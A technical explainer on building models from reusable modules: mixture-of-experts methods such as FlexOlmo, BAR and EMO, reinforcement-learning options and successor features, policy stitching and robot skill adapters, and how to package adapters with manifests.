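A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward networks that process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts and their router replace one feed-forward network.

The router is usually a small matrix with one row per expert. It multiplies each row by the token's activations x, which gives every expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds their weighted outputs:

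y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the last two experts are not run for this token. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

This arrangement saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts and so all of them have to stay loaded. Descriptions of these models therefore give both the total number of parameters and the number *active* for each token.

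### FlexOlmo: separate owners, one frozen model

Hospitals, publishers and companies often hold useful text that they cannot hand over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, wanted such owners to be able to contribute to one model without pooling their data, and to leave it again later. They began with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The recipe then works as follows:

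1. Each data owner takes a copy of the public model and turns every feed-forward network into a layer with two experts. Both start as copies of the original network.
2. The owner freezes the public expert, the attention layers and everything else that came with the public model. Training changes only the new expert and its row in the router. In the experiments, each expert trained on 50 billion tokens.
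3. The owner hands over the expert and its router row, and keeps the data.
4. Whoever assembles the final model places all the experts next to the public one and stacks their rows into a single router matrix.

The last step combines experts that were never trained together, such as one for mathematics and one for news, and the router must then divide tokens between them. This works because each expert was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. If every owner could also adjust the public expert's row in the router, one owner's scores might settle around 10 and another's around 1, and the first owner's expert would receive nearly every token after the merger. Freezing the public row keeps all scores on the same scale.

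Two further details make the contest fairer. Each new row starts as the average of *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent what a document is about) from a sample of the owner's documents, so it already points roughly towards the right subject. A new expert also gets a handicap, a negative number bᵢ, and takes a token from the public expert only if

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x

where rᵢ and r_pub are the two router rows. If the public expert scores 2, the new one scores 2.3 and the handicap is −0.5, the public expert keeps the token. The new expert therefore trains on text that clearly suits it, which should leave fewer conflicts with experts it has not met.

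Shi and colleagues tested these parts of the method in a smaller model with a public expert and experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. Removing the handicap lowered the average to 45.8, and also starting the router rows at random lowered it to 44.4. Without the coordinated training, the average dropped to 38.8. The handicap's effect could be noise, since each subtask had only 100 questions, but coordinated training with the frozen expert clearly matters.

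The full model has eight experts: the public one and one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method tested, which combines the output probabilities of separate models. The paper reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but these two averages imply about 24%. Much of the gain comes from subjects in which the public model scored very low. Scores rose from 8.2 to 48.5 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 17.2 in code, but only from 68.7 to 70.8 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests.

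Separate training gives moderately lower performance than joint training on the same amount of data. In the four-expert experiment, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after a final tuning of the router on public data. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 with the same amount of data and twice the computation.

#### What an owner can withdraw

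An owner who wants to leave asks the operator to delete one expert and one router row. The owner's training changed nothing else, so the remaining model is the same as if that owner had never joined. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

After the optional router tuning, deleting an expert could leave a faint influence from its private data in the other experts' router rows unless the operator repeats the tuning. The tuning uses public documents that resemble the private ones, chosen by a classifier trained partly on the private data. Deletion also does not affect copies of the expert that other people have already downloaded.

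An expert can leak its training data while it is part of the model. Shi and colleagues took the first 32 tokens from each of 10,000 mathematics documents, generated ten continuations for each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched it almost word for word. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a separate model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. They also extracted 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data, presumably because some openings have only one likely continuation. For sensitive text, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights.

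The seven "closed" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers could read, so the experiments did not test cooperation between real institutions. That may be changing. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open models for Danish, has based its own architecture on FlexOlmo. Size may be a more practical obstacle, because the seven added experts account for about 30 billion parameters, or roughly 4.3 billion each, far more than a LoRA file contains. *FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the design so that low-rank experts, which can differ in rank, can replace most of the full-size ones.

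### BAR: parts that learn behaviour as well as knowledge

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text, but a finished assistant goes through more stages of training. *Mid-training* continues text prediction on selected material, *supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate good answers, and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has it try problems and rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) wanted to add experts that had been through all these stages, and found that FlexOlmo's freezing made this harder.

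Reinforcement learning produced a flat reward curve when everything but the new expert was frozen. *Train separately, merge together*, Ai2's accompanying blog post, offers the hypothesis that knowledge sits largely in the feed-forward networks, whereas new habits of reasoning and formatting also require changes to the attention, embedding and output layers. The tool-use expert is a clear example, because calling a tool involves special tokens that the base model has never used, and a frozen embedding layer cannot learn what they mean. The expert scored 20.3 on a tool-use test with the embedding and output layers frozen, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. A model with no tool training scored 19.6.

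BAR, short for Branch-Adapt-Route, therefore loosens the freezing as training proceeds:

1. **Train each expert separately.** As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen one, the *anchor*, which preserves the original model's feed-forward weights. During mid-training, all shared layers stay frozen. Supervised fine-tuning also updates the embedding and output layers, and reinforcement learning updates every shared layer, including attention. The mathematics and code experts go through all the stages, while the tool-use and safety experts need only supervised fine-tuning.
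2. **Merge the experts.** The four experts and the anchor go into one model. Their shared layers have drifted apart by now, so the developer averages them.
3. **Train the router.** Everything else is frozen, and a 5% sample of the fine-tuning examples is enough.

Each expert also needs general examples mixed into its fine-tuning data. A mathematics expert fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 40.9 for one fine-tuned on general examples as well.

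Morrison and colleagues applied the recipe to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already finished post-training, and compared the results with those of six other ways of adding the same skills. The overall score is an average over seven categories, and the table shows four of them.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
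| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |
| Repeating post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| BTX: fully separate models joined as experts | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| Further post-training of the original | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 |
| Dense merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
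| Dense merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

Dense merging averages all the weights of separately trained models into one ordinary model. After mid-training, the merged model performs far worse than the model that training started from. Morrison and colleagues suggest that mid-training moves the models too far apart for averaging to work. BTX avoids averaging the feed-forward networks, but its models train with no common anchor. BTX had the best mathematics score in the table but one of the worse code scores, which is consistent with the idea that strong specialists can still combine badly.

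BAR outscored repeated post-training, but the comparison favors BAR because that baseline was not trained on the mid-training data for mathematics and code. Full retraining included that data and scored higher than BAR overall, with almost ten points more on code. The retrained models are also ordinary 7-billion-parameter networks, whereas BAR uses all five experts for every token to reach its best result and so takes more computation to run.

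BAR's chat score also fell about ten points from the original model's, a larger drop than under either kind of retraining. The individual experts had already lost most of those points before they were merged, so their training seems to be the cause. Morrison and colleagues also argue that separate training protects safety behaviour, which later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can erode in a single pipeline. The safety scores are consistent with this, but BAR's is only 1.2 points higher than that of repeated post-training.

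#### Upgrading the code expert

The better argument for BAR is that one expert can be upgraded with little effect on the model's other skills. Morrison and colleagues first built the combined model with a code expert trained on older data and without reinforcement learning. They then replaced that expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, leaving the other experts unchanged. The code score rose 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9, while scores in the other six categories changed by between −0.5 and +1.9 points. Similarly, swapping in a mathematics expert with added reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points.

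Under BAR, replacing an expert requires new training only for that expert and the router. If a team adds four domains one at a time and retrains on everything each time, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data, compared with four under BAR.

Swapping an expert still affects the rest of the model more than it does in FlexOlmo. Reinforcement learning changes the code expert's copy of the attention layers, and the averaging step mixes that copy into layers that every expert uses. Replacing the code expert therefore slightly changes how the model does mathematics. The measured side effects are small, but a developer who deletes the code expert leaves part of its training in the model unless they recompute the average without it.

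Performance also depends more than one might expect on how many experts are active at once. With four of the five active for each token, the overall score was 48.2. With three, it fell to 36.8, and the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. The mathematics expert must still have the skill, since it scored 55.8 when paired with only the anchor. Presumably the router leaves that expert out for too many of the tokens that need it.

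### EMO: letting the groups form during training

FlexOlmo and BAR both require someone to define the domains and assign data to each before training. Sorting a trillion tokens this way takes a lot of work, and the categories may not suit later needs. Wang and colleagues instead use a weaker signal already in the data, which is that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. During EMO's training, the router picks one pool of experts for each document and sends each of its tokens to experts in that pool.

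For a document of T tokens, let pₜ be the router's list of probabilities for token t. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability:

D = Top-d of (1/T) Σ pₜ

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It selects k experts for each token from the pool.

A tiny document with three tokens and four experts shows the effect, with d = 2 and k = 1:

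| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 2 would go to expert 3 in an ordinary model, but here it has to go to expert 2, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. If token 2 is a comma, expert 3 can no longer specialise in the commas of every document, because expert 2 has to handle them in documents like this one. Over many documents, this pushes experts to divide the work by subject.

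The rule conflicts with the *load-balancing* penalty that developers normally add to stop the router from sending everything to a few experts. Software often computes this penalty over a handful of documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts, while EMO is designed to keep them together. Wang and colleagues instead computed expert use over a much larger set of documents. Each document can then keep to its own pool while the documents together use all the experts, and training became stable.

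The pool size d controls how strict the rule is. With d = k, all tokens in a document use the same experts, and with d equal to the number of available experts, the rule has no effect. In a shorter training run with d fixed at 32, the model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it used 32 experts (36.6) than when it used eight (29.6) or all 128 (33.6). Wang and colleagues therefore draw d at random for each document, from k up to the full number. A model trained this way scored 33.7 with eight experts, 37.0 with 32 and 38.1 with all of them.

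#### What remains after removing most experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. To extract a part, a developer runs a few examples of the task through the model, averages the router's probabilities and keeps the highest-ranked experts in each layer. A single example can be enough if it includes worked demonstrations.

With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the matching ordinary model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 and the ordinary model about 15. On MMLU, EMO fell from 42.8 to 39.9 with 16 experts. Random guessing among four options would score 25, so EMO kept about five sixths of its advantage over guessing. On a question about how much longer one boy slept than another, the ordinary model with eight experts per layer printed "2005" over and over, while EMO with eight worked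 out the correct answer.

EMO's groups correspond to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, so small subsets are a poor choice for mixed work. On the catch-all "other" category of MMLU and a harder version of it, subsets from a shorter training run did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute this to real specialisation, but they leave the category out of their averages, so the losses of 1 and 3 points apply to focused tasks.

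The full model also scores slightly lower than the ordinary one on four of the five measures, including GSM8K, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9. Wang and colleagues say that it matches the ordinary model, and it does on MMLU, with 42.8 against 42.4.

They also added the pool rule late, to an ordinary model that had already trained on a trillion tokens. After 50 billion more tokens under the rule, the model scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 35.4 with only 16. That is a loss of 6.9 points, compared with 2.9 for EMO. A model can evidently acquire some modularity near the end of training, but less than if it follows the rule from the start.

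### Choosing between the recipes

| | FlexOlmo | BAR | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the domains | Each owner, by supplying a dataset | The developer, who needs data sorted by domain | Nobody; document boundaries are enough |
| What the parts share | A frozen public model | A frozen anchor, plus other layers averaged after training | Attention layers, router and one shared expert, all trained on everything |
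| How to replace a part | Train a new expert against the same public model and swap it in with its router row | Train a new expert, average the shared layers again and retrain the router | Fine-tune a group of experts and put it back; only a preliminary test exists |

FlexOlmo is the only one of the three that suits an owner who may need to withdraw data. EMO's experts are easy to discard, but every document also trained the attention layers, and pools of varying size spread each document's influence over many experts. Discarding EMO's medical experts saves memory and probably weakens its medical answers, but does not guarantee that the medical data has no further effect. Good scores and small files are therefore not enough for modules meant for removing hazardous knowledge.

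BAR suits a team that keeps improving particular skills, and EMO suits someone who wants to run part of a large model on limited hardware. EMO may eventually allow parts to be upgraded too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put them back among the other 96. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the group had by itself.

With these methods, an expert still depends on the model it was trained with. FlexOlmo's experts were trained to work with one particular public model, and Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading BAR's anchor currently means retraining every domain expert.

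## Reusing parts of policies learned by reinforcement learning

A policy largely creates its own inputs, because each action changes what the agent observes next, whereas a language-model adapter works on text that a user supplies. If a robot closes its gripper two centimetres short of a cup, its next camera image may show the cup lying on its side, which perhaps never happened in training. Anyone who reuses a learned skill therefore needs to know which starting situations it works from and what situation it ends in.

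A stored module of this kind can hold the policy π, a *value function* Q(s, a), and conditions for starting and stopping. The value function estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation (or *state*) s and follows the policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size. An agent can use value functions to compare stored policies without trying them out.

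### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an *option* as a policy with an initiation set and a termination condition. The *initiation set* lists the states in which the option may start. The *termination condition* β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example, an option called open-the-door may start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the option stops when the door is open.

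The conditions also limit the states the policy has to handle. A routine that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger needs to work only where the charger is in sight. If β depends only on the current state, an option that gets stuck cannot end after a time limit, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they started.

An agent can treat an option much like a single action. Ordinary actions count as options that last one step, and the usual planning and learning methods work on both. The agent can also interrupt an option before it finishes. Sutton and colleagues show that using the value estimates from planning to decide when to interrupt can give better results than the original plan.

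Two options a and b can form a new option, ab. The agent runs a until it stops and then runs b, but skips b if a stops outside b's initiation set. The composite is still a valid option even if only a runs, so skipping b is not an error under the definition. For example, if open-the-door stops with the door ajar and go-through-the-door can start only when the door is wide open, the robot stays in the corridor.

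### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

An ordinary value function mixes what will happen under a policy with what the current task pays for it. When the task changes, the values become wrong, even though the policy would still lead to the same events. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the agent picked up a red or a blue item, and each task by a list of weights w. The reward for a step is φ·w. Since w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum of future rewards:

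Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Here ψ, the *successor features*, is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows the policy. A developer who stores ψ can recalculate a policy's value for any new w with one multiplication per feature. If nobody supplies w, the agent can estimate it from the rewards it observes, which is an ordinary prediction problem.

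Suppose an agent has learned one policy for collecting red items and another for collecting blue ones. At a junction it can go left or right:

| Stored policy | Action | ψ (red, blue) | Value on its own task | Value on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained with w = (1, 0) | Left | (3, 2) | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1, trained with w = (1, 0) | Right | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2, trained with w = (0, 1) | Left | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
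| 2, trained with w = (0, 1) | Right | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Each policy goes left on its own task. The new task rewards red items and penalises blue ones, so w = (1, −1). *Generalised policy improvement* takes the action with the highest value over all stored policies:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The highest of the four values is 2, so the combined agent goes right, which neither stored policy would have done. It does this without any training on the new task. Policy 2 doesn't affect the choice at this junction, but the agent repeats the comparison after every step, and policy 2's estimates may determine a later choice. The combined agent can therefore outperform every policy in the library.

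#### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if every value estimate is within ε of the truth, the combined policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

for every state and action. With exact estimates, the agent in the example can therefore expect a return of at least 2 from going right. The guarantee weakens quickly when the estimates have errors. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 2, which reduces the promised return to zero.

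Using this result with successor features requires three assumptions. Actions must have the same consequences in the new task as in the old ones, so a heavier arm or a slippery floor makes every stored ψ out of date. The features must be able to express the new reward. The error limit ε must hold in every state, including those the agent rarely visited. Even then, the result only compares the new policy with the stored ones, so if they are all bad at the new task, the new policy may be bad too.

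A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If the stored policies are optimal for their own tasks, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest stored task + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size that the feature list can have. This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has already solved, and it suggests storing a new policy only when its w is far from the others. As a number, however, the bound can be useless. The new task (1, −1) is at distance 1 from the red task. If the agent picks up at most one item per step and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20. Returns in this setting can only lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than that anyway.

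The experimental results were better than these bounds would suggest. In a simulated building with four rooms, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones over 250 tasks in a row, with the value of each object type changing between tasks. Successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned roughly twice that of ordinary Q-learning. Versions that learned their features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance faster than one that received perfect features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this happened because the learned features were active in more places and so gave a denser training signal.

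As a simulated two-joint arm learned to reach four targets, it also got better at reaching eight others. The test was favourable because the developers had chosen the distances to all 12 targets as the features, so the features already described the eight test tasks before training began.

#### When the features do not describe the task

If a new task rewards green items, no choice of w can represent that reward, because the stored ψ contains no count of them. Features that record only the colour of each item also can't represent a reward for picking up red before blue, because the same pickup earns different amounts depending on what came earlier. In both cases the agent will still calculate values and act on them, but those values won't account for the green items or the order of pickups.

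*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees are possible even for tasks that the features cannot express exactly. Suppose ψ is exact and the best available w predicts each step's reward to within δ. The estimated value of any policy is then off by at most δ/(1 − γ). This error can enter once when the agent compares policies and once when it collects the real rewards, so the guarantee weakens by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). That is tolerable when δ is small, but leaving out green items worth 1 each makes δ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the term is then 20, so the guarantee is again empty.

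### Combining goals with AND, OR and NOT

Weights can express how much an agent should want red or blue items, but many instructions are logical, such as "fetch something that is blue and square". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) introduced a way to carry out such instructions by combining value functions. The tasks end when the agent reaches a goal and differ only in which goals give the higher of two rewards.

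Ordinary value functions do not contain enough information to combine policies for "blue" and "square" into one for "blue square". Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a wanted object gives 2 and reaching an unwanted one gives 0. A blue circle is 2 steps away, a beige square 3 steps and a blue square 14. The ordinary value for "blue" is 1.8, from the circle, and the value for "square" is 1.7, from the beige square, so neither value depends on the blue square.

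Nangue Tasse and colleagues train an *extended value function*, which has a separate value for each goal. During training, the agent receives a large penalty for ending at any goal other than the intended one, so it learns to reach every goal, including those not wanted in its task. To combine two tasks, AND takes the smaller of their values for each goal, and OR takes the larger. NOT adds the value for a task where every goal is wanted to the value for a task where none is, then subtracts the original task's value.

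| Task | Blue circle | Beige square | Blue square | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Blue circle |
| Square | −0.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | Beige square |
| Blue AND square | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Blue square |
| Blue OR square | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | Blue circle |
| NOT blue | −0.2 | 1.7 | −1.4 | Beige square |
| Average of blue and square | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Blue circle |

Earlier work used averaging as an approximation to AND. In the last row, averaging sends the agent to the wrong object because it gives half the reward to objects that meet only one condition.

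With K base tasks, the operators can express up to 2^(2^K) tasks. In a grid of four rooms, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to reach either of the top rooms and, separately, either of the left rooms. By combining what it had learned, the agent could perform 16 tasks in total, including "neither top nor left", which leads to the bottom-right room that neither base task rewards. They also combined "collect blue objects" with "collect squares" in a small video game where the agent saw only images. The agent carried out the AND, OR and exclusive-or combinations without further training.

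The proof assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and consequences, and that the consequences are not random. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that under these assumptions even the base tasks are mostly redundant. Across single tasks and their logical combinations, which exclude averages, each goal column in the table holds only two different values, one for when the object is wanted and one for when it isn't. Two value functions, for "everything is wanted" and "nothing is wanted", therefore contain all the necessary numbers. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used seven base tasks for an environment with 40 goals. The reusable skill is the ability to reach each goal, and the logical operations can be applied to an ordinary list of wanted goals.

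This arrangement can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a short, slippery corridor leads to goal A or goal B with equal probability, and two long, safe routes each lead to one of them. An agent whose only goal is A or only goal is B should take the safe route to it. An agent that can finish at either goal should take the corridor, which neither of the others uses. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which every set of goals may need its own policy. For 40 goals, that is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, policies. This is a worst case, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found combined policies that were optimal or nearly so in their own tests with random transitions.

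### Joining a robot part to a task part

All these methods keep the agent's body fixed. Devin, Gupta and colleagues (*Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, 2016) instead split the policy network into a task module that any robot could use and a robot module that worked for every task on that robot. In simulation, they combined task and robot modules that had never been trained together.

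Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Stitching*, use a similar division. The task module g turns information about the object and its destination into 128 numbers. The robot module f combines these with the robot's joint angles and chooses the movement:

action = f(g(task state), robot state)

To give robot 2 the task that robot 1 learned, a developer connects robot 1's task module to robot 2's robot module. The shapes match, but the combination may not work at all. Training gives the 128 numbers a shared meaning within each pair of task and robot modules, but that meaning can differ between pairs. One run might represent "the goal is to the left" as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). Jian and colleagues found such differences even between runs with the same robot and task, when only the random starting point changed. The representations were roughly rotated or mirrored copies of each other,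 a problem that also affects transfers between language models.

Their solution replaces absolute positions with comparisons. They collect task states from two preliminary policies, group them into 128 clusters and choose one *anchor* state near the centre of each. The interface then carries the cosine similarity between the current state's representation and each anchor's. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers, so it stays the same if one training run rotates all the representations by 90 degrees. Both policies must train with this interface and the same anchors, so the method does not help with older modules trained without them.

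On a physical UR5 arm pushing a cube, the stitched policy succeeded in 40% of 20 trials without further training. The same modular design without alignment never succeeded, although it touched the cube in 75% of trials. After fine-tuning in simulation and five more hours on the real arm, the success rate was 90% with alignment and 60% without it. The two robots in this experiment were the same arm with and without a locked joint, so it did not test moving a skill between different machines.

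The simulated results are weaker. In the three easier combinations, alignment raised immediate success from 7–14% to 17–27%. In the five harder ones, no method exceeded 15%, and the unaligned version did slightly better in three of them. Alignment seems necessary for reliable stitching, but it cannot give a module trained on pushing the ability to lift.

### Skill adapters for robot models

Many newer robot systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers can store a skill for a VLA as a LoRA adapter instead of a whole policy. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained one adapter for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks on the robot model GR00T N1.5, and found another version of the alignment problem.

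In a VLA, the *action interface* converts between physical movements and the network's internal numbers, which includes scaling them. Ordinary fine-tuning may set the scale separately for each task, so an output of 1 could mean 10 centimetres for one adapter and 30 for another. Each adapter's weights compensate for its own scale, but averaged weights fit neither scale. When Zhang and colleagues merged adapters with separate interfaces, four standard merging methods averaged 17.0% success. The average was 52.8% when all the adapters used one frozen interface. In one scene, the robot's base drifted 54 centimetres under a policy merged from adapters with separate interfaces, compared with 0.1 centimetres when the adapters shared an interface.

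Freezing the interface did not measurably reduce the individual adapters' success rate, which was 65.6% with freezing and 64.1% without. Like FlexOlmo's frozen public expert, the frozen interface gives separately trained parts something in common from the start.

The full method, PolicyWeave, ranks the adapters before deciding which to use. It measures how strongly each adapter's changes to the attention layers respond to the first camera images and the instruction, then adds up the scores from eight layers. If the same adapter ranks first no matter which one of the eight layers is left out, PolicyWeave uses it alone. Otherwise it merges the few highest-ranked adapters. The table shows average success over the 18 tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

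| Method | After imitation of demonstrations | After added reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The right adapter for each task | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7% | 74.1% |
| Best method that merges all adapters | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| One model trained on all tasks | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Plain average of all adapters | 49.6% | 52.3% |

PolicyWeave mostly preserves improvements to single skills, while the other merged policies mostly lose them. For example, reinforcement learning raised the kitchen-navigation adapter's score from 22% to 68%. PolicyWeave scored 62% on that task, and no method that merged all the adapters scored above 22%.

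On a real robot arm with four tasks, PolicyWeave succeeded in 67.5% of 80 trials, compared with 42.5% for GR00T trained on all four tasks together. It ranked the correct adapter first every time, so this is better evidence for keeping specialists separate than for merging them. So are the results on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer simulated tasks, where PolicyWeave used an average of 1.076 adapters, so at most 38 of the 500 attempts involved merging. In those attempts, merging raised success from 36.4% with the top-ranked adapter alone to 63.6%, but always merging two adapters lowered overall success from 73.2% to 66.2%.

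Other systems divide the work by type of movement. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-place entry in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge for household robots. The entry has separate adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, and a router switches between them based on the predicted current skill. In *MAST-VLA* (2026), the skill label only shifts the router's scores, and the current input can still override it. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) covers robots that learn one skill after another. Its method uses a gate to combine a short-term and a long-term LoRA pathway, and keeps compressed records of old tasks for practice.

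### Running skills in sequence

A LoRA file contains only weights and has no equivalent of an option's initiation set, so if a router activates the picking adapter while the drawer is half closed, the adapter will still produce movements. The BEHAVIOR entry partly addresses this by starting the training examples for picking, opening and closing early enough to include the pushing and turning movements that come just before. This presumably prepares the adapter for more of the positions from which it may have to take over, but it will still run from an unsuitable one.

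Small failure rates add up over a sequence of skills. If five skills each succeed 90% of the time, and independently, the whole sequence succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of attempts. If only 80% of successes leave the robot in a state from which the next skill can start, the figure drops to 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9)⁴ = 24%, although each skill would still succeed 90% of the time when tested from its usual starting position. Developers can detect this gap by saving the states in which one skill ends and starting the next skill's tests from them. Retrying a failed skill can recover some of the loss, provided the failure hasn't put the object out of reach.

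Zhang and colleagues measured a similar gap on LIBERO-10. At their best moment, policies that merged all ten adapters with a shared interface met an average of 54–61% of the conditions for success, but they completed only 14–28% of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to control errors that accumulate over longer sequences. PolicyWeave met 86.4% of the conditions and completed 75.4% of the tasks. However, each of its adapters had trained on a complete task, so these results do not cover handovers between separately trained skills.

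## Packaging, storing and running modules

An adapter's weights do not record the conditions under which it works, whether it is for a robot or a language model. A team that receives only a language-model adapter's matrices has to guess which model they belong to and what kind of prompt to use.

To turn trained weights into something that another team can use, a developer can proceed as follows:

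1. Save the module's matrices separately from the base model, in a format that can hold only data.
2. Record which base model they belong to, and where and how strongly they attach to it.
3. Define what the module takes in and returns, and wrap it in an ordinary function that enforces this.
4. Load the package on a clean machine with a fresh copy of the base model, and compare its answers with those from the original machine. This catches settings that existed only in the training script.
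5. Run the tests, add the results to the package and sign everything together.

The receiving team then verifies the signature, checks that it has the right base model and repeats some of the tests.

### The manifest

A *manifest* is the file that lists what a package contains and needs. It should identify the base model by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the model file changes the hash, even if the filename stays the same.

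| Field | What it should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, and a hash of its weights | The adapter loads onto a sibling model with the same shapes and damages its answers |
| Attachment points | The matrices and layers that the module changes | The loader skips some corrections or puts them in the wrong place |
| Rank and scaling | r and α | The correction has the wrong strength |
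| Tokenizer and prompt format | The version that splits text into tokens, the chat layout and any activating tokens | The module meets a layout it never saw in training, or never switches on |
| Input and output contract | Permitted inputs, the form and meaning of the output, generation settings | The application misreads a correct answer |
| Training data and teacher | Datasets, and any model that wrote the training answers | Users cannot check for test questions in the data or for traits of the teacher |
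| Licence | Terms for the module, its base model and its data | A team may have to withdraw a product |
| Tests passed | Scores with and without the module, and the test versions | Users cannot tell a weak module from a faulty installation |
| Known bad combinations | Modules that conflict with this one, and at what strength | The next team repeats the failure |

A loader can work out the rank r from the shapes of the matrices, but it can't work out α. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) trained adapters with r = 16 and α = 32, so the correct scaling factor, α/r, is 2. A program that assumed α = r would apply these adapters at half strength. The adapters might still help a little, so this kind of mistake is hard to notice.

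A module's output contract has to specify what the output means as well as its format. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter that rates how certain the base model's answer is with a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit d means 10d + 5 percent, so 7 means 75%. These ratings are valid only for answers from the adapter's own base model. If the adapter is given another model's answer, it will still return a digit, and a format check won't catch the mistake.

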